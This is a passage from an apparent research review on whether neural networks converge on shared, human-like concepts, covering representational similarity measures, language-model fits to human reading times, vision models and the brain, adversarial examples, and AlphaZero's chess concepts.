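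### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap measures similarity within small regions and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on distances. Either difference could explain the collapse of CKA.

To separate them, they needed a measure that covers the whole layout and ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In the earlier example, the image network's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The text network's tree links cat to bus instead of wolf to car, so three of its four links match.

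Tree overlap rose with network size even after the correction for chance, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.97. You et al. then gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. Under a fairly strict version of this rule, both kinds of overlap fell to about 6% of their original values, and the upward trend with size flattened as the rule got stricter. They concluded that networks converge on relations at every scale, but not on distances.

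Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the tree is a poor test of the overall layout. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the networks differ on the only link that shows how animals relate to vehicles. In the real networks, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger networks. Most of the evidence for global convergence therefore repeated the evidence for local convergence.

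Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction that removed the trend in CKA. Shuffling gives a threshold for the best match over all layers, and this threshold rises with the number of dimensions a network uses. A layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole network, even if the real match is in another layer. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85. It seems unlikely that the larger models were really that much less like the image networks. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Networks may be converging in overall geometry after all, but the present measurements don't settle the question.

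### Fifteen million pictures

Two networks can agree on a picture's nearest neighbour simply because there are few alternatives. Among only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a red sports car may have no close match, and its nearest neighbour may just be another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlaps in the larger collection are tiny, but still far above chance.

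Koepke and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with cars. In a large collection, the image network matches a photo of a car to another taken from the same angle, while the language model matches a caption to another about the same model of car. Both matches are sensible. Pairs of networks with the same type of input didn't show this drop in agreement, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed it. The researchers concluded that image and text networks share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

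The size of the drop depends on how neighbours are counted. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the closest one in 1.5 million. If the number of neighbours grows with the collection to always cover the closest 1%, the overlap hardly changes. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the drop is at least partly due to looking at shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues reported the same stability but concluded that the original test had only measured coarse agreement. In their view, even the "local" neighbourhoods that survive Gröger's correction are broad categories.

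The measurements agree, and the dispute is over how fine a match "convergence" requires.

The disagreement about cars matters less for the natural abstraction hypothesis than one might conclude from the numbers. Sorting cars by angle produces different groups from sorting them by model, but people have both concepts and switch between them easily. The two networks could be using different concepts from a shared set. Their disagreement also seems to come from their inputs rather than their computational limits, since networks with the same type of input kept agreeing.

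Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models and found that the rise in overlap with model strength levelled off, which bears directly on the capacity hypothesis.

### Why neighbours might agree when distances don't

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation of the whole pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suppose that every object has a short list of attributes, which is the same for all networks. A cat might have "animal", "furry" and "pet". In their model, each network gives every attribute a direction in its activity and represents an object by adding up the directions of the object's attributes, each multiplied by a weight. The directions, the weights and some random error vary between networks.

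If the error is small and the directions interfere little with one another, two objects provably lie close together roughly when they share enough attributes. Strong networks should then place the same objects near one another. The distances can still differ, because one network might give the attribute "pet" a large weight and another a small one.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the parts of this account separately. They used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activity into items, which often matched better between image and text networks than the raw activity did. Subtracting each network's average activity, which removes some of its individual bias, also made networks more alike. Language models were more alike on common words than on rare ones. The difference between them shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as errors do when an estimate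 uses more samples. A word that appears 100 times as often would show about a tenth of the difference.

If this is right, the shared part is a list of separate attributes, which is close to the small, discrete set of concepts that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. But the evidence for discreteness is weaker than it looks, because a sparse autoencoder describes any activity as a combination of separate items, whether or not the network works that way.

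On this account, network width also has a real effect, because narrow networks rely more on superposition and the resulting interference distorts their similarities. Across 30 networks, those with more dimensions had less interference between attribute directions. Some of the rise in CKA with width could therefore be genuine, with a looser memory limit making networks more alike by letting them store the same attributes with less interference.

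### Similar encodings and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models as they worked on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a simple classifier could tell from the model's activity whether its answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

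They conclude that the models encode a question in similar ways and then reason differently. The drop is large and appeared in nearly every pair, but it doesn't prove that the models reason differently. The last layers of a language model prepare its next word, and these models have different vocabularies, so activity in those layers could diverge even if the models had reached the answer by the same steps.

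The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which implies that networks should agree most where they model the world well. The scores are not corrected for width, and each group contained only about 200 problems, so chance could account for much of both scores. But neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to chance, showed the same pattern. The models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which Usama and Chang think makes their activity more alike.

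Mathematics was the exception, because the models were more alike on the problems they solved (0.89) than on the ones they failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that few correct methods exist for arithmetic, while many lines of thought can lead to the right answer about science or everyday life. Their explanation is much the same idea as Minsky's sparseness principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result and haven't tested it separately.

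The study's most troublesome finding for any claim of convergence is that untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their neighbour overlap was higher too. Shuffling wouldn't expose this problem, because untrained networks of similar design do respond similarly to the same text. A high score can therefore reflect a real similarity that has nothing to do with what the networks learned about the world.

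### Networks that predict what happens next

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, varied only one part of a network's design. Their networks learned to predict how a simulated scene would change after an action, such as pushing a block or pulling a rope. Each network made its predictions with a six-layer transformer, which received its view of the scene from one of several pretrained image networks with fixed weights. Most of these image networks were transformers with different training, but one was a ResNet, an older design that analyzes an image starting from small overlapping patches.

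The researchers chose the predictor that planned most reliably and measured how similar the others became to it during training. The predictors attached to two other types of transformer grew steadily more similar to it in most of the five environments. Their similarity usually fell below that of the image networks early in training and then rose again, so they hadn't simply inherited it. Li and colleagues also joined part of one predictor to part of another through a small adapter. Several of these hybrids could plan with limited loss of performance, which suggests that the two parts used compatible information.

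The predictor attached to the ResNet stayed the least similar to the reference network in all five environments. It also often performed poorly, succeeding in 26% of attempts at the block-pushing task, compared with the reference network's 90%. The Platonic hypothesis only concerns competent networks, so low similarity in such cases doesn't count against it. But in one maze the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based networks, and was still less similar to the reference than they were. Design therefore seems to matter apart from competence. The ResNet and the transformers were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that design alone was responsible.

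### What the activity represents

We can know that two networks have similar activity without knowing what that activity represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to machine learning a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a mental state occurs whenever a creature sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". A record of when the state occurs fits both descriptions. Similarity scores are computed from records of this kind, so they can't show which description is right either.

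Some philosophers hold that a state's content depends on its function, which evolution or learning gives it. If a creature uses a state to avoid being bitten by dogs, the state probably represents dogs. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the rest of a network does with a piece of activity. Usama and Chang tried something similar. They found activity, partly shared between different models, that was related to whether an answer would be correct. When they removed it, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed, so the models apparently made little use of it.

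*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks with different inputs align, but objects to the idea that they converge on reality, because reality isn't a representation and so a representation couldn't turn into it. Huh and colleagues can avoid this objection by saying that networks converge on the same statistical model of their observations, which is all the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Fodor's problem is harder to avoid, because two networks might agree about every dog in the test photographs but disagree about horses in fog. They would then have different categories that the test didn't distinguish.

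### Shared data, designs and training

All these networks learned from material that people made. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and decided what to put on the web. Two language models may well have trained on many of the same pages. If both represent "cat" and "dog" similarly, the reason could be that cats and dogs are alike, or that English speakers mention them together.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied how much training data two networks shared and, separately, how much their tasks overlapped. Labeling the same examples differently let the researchers change the task without changing the data. Usama and Chang cite the results as evidence that both kinds of overlap make networks more alike. Shared data can't be the whole explanation, however. Huh and colleagues describe older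 work in which an image network trained on objects was largely compatible with one trained on places, although humans had chosen both sets of photographs.

Comparisons between image and text networks involve the least similar data and give some of the lowest scores. Even these networks have much in common in their design, since most are transformers and all learn by small adjustments to their weights. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI systems think like people, and that methods can succeed because they suit the available computer chips. Those chips impose a computational limit that every network in these studies shares. Varying the number of weights from one billion to 70 billion shows the effect of loosening one limit, but not what a mind would learn on hardware suited to different operations.

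The test items come from people too. A category that a network has but no human uses would affect the scores only if the test set contained things it separates, and nobody would have known to include them.

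## Comparisons between AI models and people

Networks can resemble one another without resembling people, whose computational limits are very different. Oh and Linzen note in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. A language model can also look back at thousands of earlier words exactly, while a reader soon forgets the exact wording of the last paragraph. If shared limits make minds alike, models should become less like people as they move away from human limits, whereas if the structure of the world makes them alike, a more capable model should be at least as human-like as a weaker one.

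### Why surprising words take longer to read

Researchers can compare how people and language models read because both predict upcoming words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability *p*, and the word's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

People usually take a few milliseconds longer to read a word for each additional bit of surprisal. One explanation is that readers prepare for likely continuations, so an unlikely word makes them revise more of their interpretation of the sentence. A logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time makes sense because the probabilities of successive words multiply, while their reading times add.

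To test a model, researchers first predict how long people spend on each word from simple properties such as its length. Then they add the model's surprisal for each word and measure how much the predictions improve. The reading times come from eye-tracking cameras or from experiments in which people press a key to reveal each word.

### Larger models became worse at predicting readers

For years, the models that were best at guessing the next word were also best at predicting human reading times. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. In each family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and larger models did worse. This held both for 181 people who pressed a key to move through ten stories and for ten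 people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials.

The larger models' predictions were least accurate for nouns and adjectives, especially in names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so it predicts almost no delay, but people slow down at names. On the words that accounted for most of the error, surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest, so the largest models gave those words over four times the probability. Oh and Schuler think the larger models had memorised rare sequences from more text than any person could read.

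A follow-up study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), separated the effects of model size and amount of training. Most models predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and became less accurate with more training. The decline was mainly due to the amount of training data. Models also needed a certain size to capture human expectations.

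This looks more like a difference in knowledge than a difference in concepts. A model that has memorised where Elvis Presley was born will predict "Tupelo", which will surprise a reader who doesn't know the fact, but both can have the same concept of a city. Oh and Linzen describe a similar effect with experts. Some training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how people with that expertise read, but too much made them worse.

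### Does a worse memory make a model more human?

Oh and Linzen distinguish this excess of stored knowledge from an excess of short-term memory. When a text repeats a passage, models predict every word with near certainty the second time. People read the repeated passage faster, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word. People also get stuck on sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb. Models predict that readers will have only slight difficulty there, possibly because the models can keep several interpretations open at once.

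One remedy is to limit the model's memory for earlier words, and early attempts seemed to work. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, improved the fit to human reading by restricting models' access to earlier words. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, also improved the fit by training models to favour recent words.

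Thamma and Heilbron (2025) got a different result in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They trained small transformers in pairs, with the same starting weights and text in the same order. One network in each pair had perfect memory. The other remembered the last ten tokens perfectly, and its memory of anything earlier faded with distance. The table shows what changed when memory faded. Grammar scores are the percentage of sentence pairs in which the network preferred the grammatical sentence. The other columns give the change in log-likelihood, a measure of how well surprisal accounts for reading times, so negative numbers mean a worse fit.

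| Words in training set | Grammar score | Fit to key-press reading times | Fit to eye-tracking times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | +1.0 points | −176 | −17 |
| 100 million | +2.3 points | −98 | −18 |

The networks that forgot learned English slightly better but predicted people's reading times less accurately. Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation for the better learning is that most grammatical links join nearby words, and a fading memory focuses the network on those words. They expect the benefit to shrink when networks have enough text to learn this without help. The buffer was essential, because networks whose memory began to fade without delay learned worse than those with perfect memory. Memorisation can't easily explain the less accurate predictions, since the networks that forgot were trained on no more text than a child hears and did not underestimate reading times for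 rare words more than the other networks did.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tested a wider range of memory limits, using two network sizes, three training sets and six collections of reading times. Some networks gave less weight to distant words. Others could look back only two, three or five tokens in each layer. A third type forgot more or less depending on which words came in between. None of these networks fitted the reading times significantly better than an ordinary transformer, and those with short windows fitted significantly worse in every setting. The third type fitted best in five of the six settings, which is consistent with theories that attribute human forgetting to interference from similar items, but the differences could be due to chance.

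All the networks in these two experiments were small. Among Bu's networks, those that predicted the next word better still fit readers better, so they hadn't reached the point where large models start to diverge from people. The experiments make it doubtful that any simple memory limit makes a model human-like, but they don't show how such a limit would affect a model with billions of weights.

### A human-like reader inside the model

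Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a simpler explanation for the decline, arguing that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. The eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, and the brain needs over a tenth of a second to prepare the movement, so it must often decide to move on before it has fully combined the previous words into a meaning.

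Michaelov and Levy followed ten models through training. In nearly all cases, a model's surprisal matched reading times best when its predictions most resembled these short-range statistics. The match then weakened as the model learned longer patterns. This may seem to conflict with the poor results of Bu and colleagues' short-window networks. The difference could be partly due to method. Michaelov and Levy correlated surprisal directly with reading times, while Bu and colleagues first accounted for how common each word is, which is a large part of what short-range statistics capture.

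A model that has learned longer patterns may still contain the simpler predictions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues objected that earlier studies had looked only at a model's final output. They also had transformers guess the next word early by skipping their later layers, and compared 21 models of up to 66 billion weights with 15 sets of human data. When they used the layer of each model that best fitted the human data, the larger models generally fitted people as well as the smaller ones or better.

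The early layers of large language models made predictions similar to those based on how often one word follows another, and they fitted eye movements best. Later layers better predicted slower human responses, such as a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The models apparently compute something like a reader's quick guess in their early layers and improve on it in later ones.

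Picking the best layer favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from, an effect Gröger and colleagues found in comparisons between networks. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in many of the large models most inner layers beat the best final-layer score in their family. But in a task where people chose between two possible next words, larger models fitted the human data worse whichever layer the researchers used. The same was true of eye movements in several languages other than English.

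If the result holds up, a model that exceeds human limits mostly keeps human-like expectations and adds to them, much as Bob's finer categories preserve Alice's. But next-word probabilities measure behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about concepts.

### Image models and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then look for a weighted sum of the network's activity that predicts how strongly each of the monkey's neurons fires. During the 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were generally better at predicting neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects, but this trend later reversed.

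In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that more accurate networks were no longer better at predicting the activity of inferotemporal neurons. In three experiments, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made worse predictions. The researchers also had recordings that showed which parts of a picture the neurons responded to, and the more accurate networks relied on different parts. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts that people find important, higher accuracy no longer meant less resemblance to the brain. Highly accurate networks therefore don't have to see differently from primates, even if ordinary training tends to make them do so.

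Later studies disagree about whether the resemblance is falling or has just stopped rising. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying size and data separately. As they scaled the networks up, the match with human behaviour kept improving, while the match with neurons levelled off. In a 2025 paper, Linsley and two colleagues reported that progress on three tests of similarity to primates had stalled and in some cases reversed. The networks in Linsley's earlier comparison differed in design, training method and data as well as accuracy, so Gokce and Schrimpf's experiment is better evidence about size alone. It gives little support to the idea that greater capacity itself makes a network less like a brain.

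### Patterns that people don't notice

Image classifiers also make a kind of mistake that people don't. Someone who knows how a classifier works can alter each pixel of an apple photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier will label it a toaster with high confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they respond to real patterns that people ignore. They altered pictures slightly until a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the pictures to match. To a person, the new labels were nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. But a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63% of ordinary pictures across ten classes. The faint patterns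 added by the alterations were the only useful link between the training pictures and their labels, so those patterns must also help identify real cats and frogs.

A made-up example shows why a neural network would use faint details that people don't rely on. Suppose that 1,000 such details in a photograph each indicate whether it shows a cat or a dog, and that each is right only 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time. A computer can weigh all 1,000 at once with little computation. A person can't do this deliberately and relies on features such as ears and snouts instead. But anyone who can shift every faint detail slightly toward the wrong answer can reverse the vote without changing the ears or the snout.

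Here the difference in what the hardware computes easily seems to produce categories that cut across human ones, since the network classifies some pictures that people call apples as toasters. Computation may not be the only cause, because the eye blurs and loses fine detail before the brain can use it. People are also somewhat sensitive to the patterns that change the network's classifications. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture altered to make a network classify it as a cat slightly more often than chance would predict.

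The faint patterns also seem useful only for a narrow purpose. In another 2023 study, Ang Li and colleagues found them much less useful than ordinary features in networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of pictures. This fits Wentworth's condition that only fairly general-purpose minds should converge on the same abstractions, since training a network only to sort photographs into a fixed list of classes does little to discourage shortcuts.

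### A classifier that looks at several resolutions

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to remove these patterns by changing the classifier's design. Their network receives a stack of copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. A faint pattern that alternates between slightly lighter and darker pixels averages out in a blurrier copy, while the outline of an elephant survives. An attacker therefore has to fool the network at every scale at once.

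Kulveit's main example in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is a redesigned image classifier. The image changes that fooled it made sense to people. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet photographs arrive at human-like concepts of mountains and elephants only if their design makes them treat a picture similarly at different scales.

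But later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that the classifier is much less robust than it appeared. Attackers usually find the best alteration by calculating how each pixel affects the network's answer. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining predictions made this calculation unreliable, so the original attacks failed even though the classifier was vulnerable. Using methods that account for this, Zhang and colleagues cut its accuracy under attack from 48% and 62% to less than 15% on two standard collections of small pictures.

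Their attack could change each colour value by only about 3% of its full range, far too little to give an elephant spikes. The network must therefore still respond to patterns that people barely notice, and the weaker attacks happened to find only the errors that looked meaningful. The design may still have made the classifier's concepts somewhat more human, since the same attacks on ordinary classifiers mostly produce what looks like noise. But Kulveit's conclusion requires a much larger improvement than the one that remained after the re-evaluation.

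### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists often study how people and models organise ordinary objects by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the car from a cat, a dog and a car must find the cat and the dog more like each other than like the car. From many such answers, a computer can work out a short list of properties, such as being an animal or being made of metal, that explains most of the choices.

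Changde Du and colleagues published the largest study of this kind on language models in 2025. They collected 4.7 million choices about sets of three objects, drawn from a list of 1,854, from two models, one that worked from text and one that also handled pictures. This was a small sample of the about one billion possible sets. Sixty-six properties accounted well for the models' choices, and most of them were easy for people to interpret. The properties also predicted activity in areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces.

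This agreement is impressive, but both models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which cats and dogs are called pets and cars are not. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the same method to an older image classifier whose only training text was its category labels. Some of the properties behind its choices were ones that people also use, but it relied mostly on visual properties such as shape and texture, while people relied more on what the objects are and what they are for. Some of its properties looked human-like in the pictures that scored highest on them, but were noticeably different when the researchers compared the rest.

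An earlier study by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, published in 2023, compared many image networks to test what causes the differences. A network's training data and the task it learned affected how well it predicted people's odd-one-out choices much more than its size and design, which made almost no difference. So for this kind of similarity, changing a network's capacity within the tested range does little to make its concepts more or less human-like.

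Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) that image networks represent fine distinctions well, such as those between breeds of dog, but represent broad ones poorly, such as the one between living and manufactured things. They trained one network to imitate human choices, used it to generate many more choices, and adjusted other networks to match. The adjusted networks agreed better with people on both fine and broad distinctions, and became better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

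When a network forced to adopt human categories improves at other tasks, that is modest evidence for natural abstractions. If the categories were arbitrary, adopting them should have made the network worse at those tasks or, at best, left its performance unchanged. But people also designed the tasks, and a network with human categories would do better at tasks based on those categories even if they were arbitrary.

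### Do language models compress more than people?

Chen Shani and colleagues claimed in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) that people and language models summarise the world in different ways. They took about 1,000 words from classic psychology experiments, in which people had sorted items into 34 categories such as birds and furniture and rated how typical each item was. They then grouped the models' representations of the same words. The groups matched the human categories far better than chance, but the representations only weakly reflected differences in typicality, such as most people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

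Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories with a formula based on rate-distortion theory. The formula adds the bits needed to record an item's category to the error from treating all members of that category alike. The models' categories scored better. The researchers concluded that language models compress information aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories because they need flexibility and detail.

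The scoring gives the models a large advantage because it measures error with the model's own representations, even for the human categories. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with a whale at 0, a shark at 1, a bat at 10 and a robin at 11. Grouping the whale with the shark and the bat with the robin gives a total squared error of 1. Grouping the whale with the bat, because both are mammals, and the shark with the robin gives an error of 100. On a scale that placed animals by how they bear and feed their young, the second grouping would have the smaller error. The computer formed each model's groups to keep the error small on that model's scale, so the human categories could hardly have scored better.

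When Zaslavsky and colleagues scored human colour words by how similar colours look to people, the words came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Human categories for animals and furniture may be just as efficient when similarity is measured by human judgement, and nobody has shown otherwise. The typicality finding doesn't depend on the formula in this way, so it is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people. But it comes from words presented alone, and a model might represent "robin" more as people do when the word appears in a sentence about garden birds. Larger models were not consistently closer to people or further away, and some small, older models matched human categories as well as much larger ones.

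### Separating human data from human limits

Brain scans let researchers compare language models with people without having either make choices. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that used functional MRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Most of the studies used a model's internal activity to predict the brain's response to a story or sentence, much as Linsley and colleagues did with monkeys and pictures. The review examined whether the Platonic representation hypothesis extends to brains, and concluded that larger and more capable models generally resemble the brain more. In one study, each doubling of a model's size increased the resemblance by about the same amount. Middle layers usually matched the brain best, which fits Kuribayashi's finding about reading.

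The review classifies each study as agreeing or disagreeing with the hypothesis but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. One study in it casts doubt on the main trend. A larger model provides more numbers from which to predict brain activity, which can improve the prediction even if the numbers mean nothing. When the study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

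Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further training made them better at predicting words but no more like the brain. Together with Oh's results on reading, this suggests that the amount of text a person encounters is enough to produce most of the measurable resemblance, and that further text mostly teaches a model things people don't know. These results don't show that a model would resemble the brain without human text, because that text reflects what people chose to say.

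With vision models, researchers can vary the content of the training data. In 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta trained versions of the image network DINOv3 from scratch, varying its size, the length of its training and the kind of pictures it saw (ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells). DINOv3 learns without category labels. The researchers compared the networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs.

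Larger networks, longer training and ordinary photographs each improved the match with the human brain, and combining them gave the best match. This result goes against the idea that minds with more capacity become less human, at least for vision and within the range of sizes tested. But networks of the same design trained only on satellite or microscope images matched the brain less well. They had the same computational limits and the same training rule, so the difference must come from the training images. People take ordinary photographs from human height and of things they care about, so these differ from satellite images in both physical scale and choice of subject. The experiment doesn't separate these two influences.

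## Chess concepts from a system that searches far more than people do

The language and image models compared with people so far learned mostly from text that people wrote or pictures that people took, so any concepts they share with people could come from that data. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It saw no human games, so shared data can't explain any chess concepts it has in common with people. It also became stronger than any human, and it examines far more lines of play than a person can.

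### How AlphaZero learns and searches

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the game's result. The search tries out continuations, mostly ones the network rates highly, and uses the network to assess the positions they lead to. After many trials, the search usually chooses moves better than the network does alone. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. The version that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* started with random weights and trained for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions from its own games.

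According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), AlphaZero ran up to 10,000 trials on a single chess puzzle. But its concepts are in the network, which doesn't change during the search. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) compares this to a strong human player, who learns concepts over hundreds or thousands of games and only applies them during a game. The network assesses each position in a single pass, which is more like a grandmaster's first glance than an hour of analysis. The extra searching therefore affects the network's concepts indirectly, by giving it better answers to learn from.

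### Testing for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues represented each concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For king safety and other complicated concepts, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human knowledge written into it. They also wrote 116 formulas themselves.

For each concept, the researchers recorded the network's activity on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, called a probe, to match the value of the concept's formula as closely as possible. They scored the probe on positions they hadn't used to fit it, and repeated the process for every layer and many stages of training.

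A probe could succeed just because a concept is easy to calculate from the board, so the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to the untrained network. For many concepts, these probes scored low, while probes fitted to the trained network scored much higher. The network can't add information about king safety, because the board already contains everything needed to work it out. But it can put that information in a form that a limited observer can use, in this case a probe that can only calculate weighted sums.

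Probes predicted many human concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. Their scores often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tested how well various concepts explained AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The table shows roughly when different kinds of knowledge appeared.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total value of a side's pieces) and space begin to account for AlphaZero's estimates |
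| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter, with a large increase from 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts the standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | Its piece values settle close to the conventional ones |

The piece values are especially good evidence of convergence because the rules of chess don't specify them. Human players value a knight or bishop at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. AlphaZero arrived at similar ratios by itself.

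Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000. He thought the main improvement after that was in king safety. Human beginners also usually learn the value of the pieces before they learn to judge an attack on the king.

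### Where AlphaZero differs from the human formulas

As AlphaZero got stronger, its activity first became more similar to Stockfish's formula for threats, then less similar. McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its worst errors. In all 12 of these where the probe favoured White too much, Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange.

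They suggest that the two programs' searches explain this. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's score has to account for the coming capture. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula doesn't need to account for what is about to happen. They didn't test this explanation, but it illustrates how the way a system computes could change what goes into one of its concepts. The difference is easy to translate, since a chess player can understand both versions of the score.

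Some other differences probably have little to do with computational limits. In one common opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Of four separately trained AlphaZero networks, two gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and two gave the other at least 88%. On this choice, two of these networks can differ as much as either could from a person.

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

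### Extracting concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions from late in its training preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts that explain these disagreements late in training.

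For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. A candidate concept was a set of weights on the units in one layer of the network, with as many weights as possible set to zero. The weighted sum of the units' activity had to be at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the rejected lines, or at least as low for plans that work by preventing something. For example, if two units have activity 3 and 1 at one step of the preferred line, and 1 and 4 at the matching step of a rejected line, weights of 1 and 0 meet the condition at that step because the sums are 3 and 1. Any other position where the same weights separated good lines from bad ones counted as an example of the concept.

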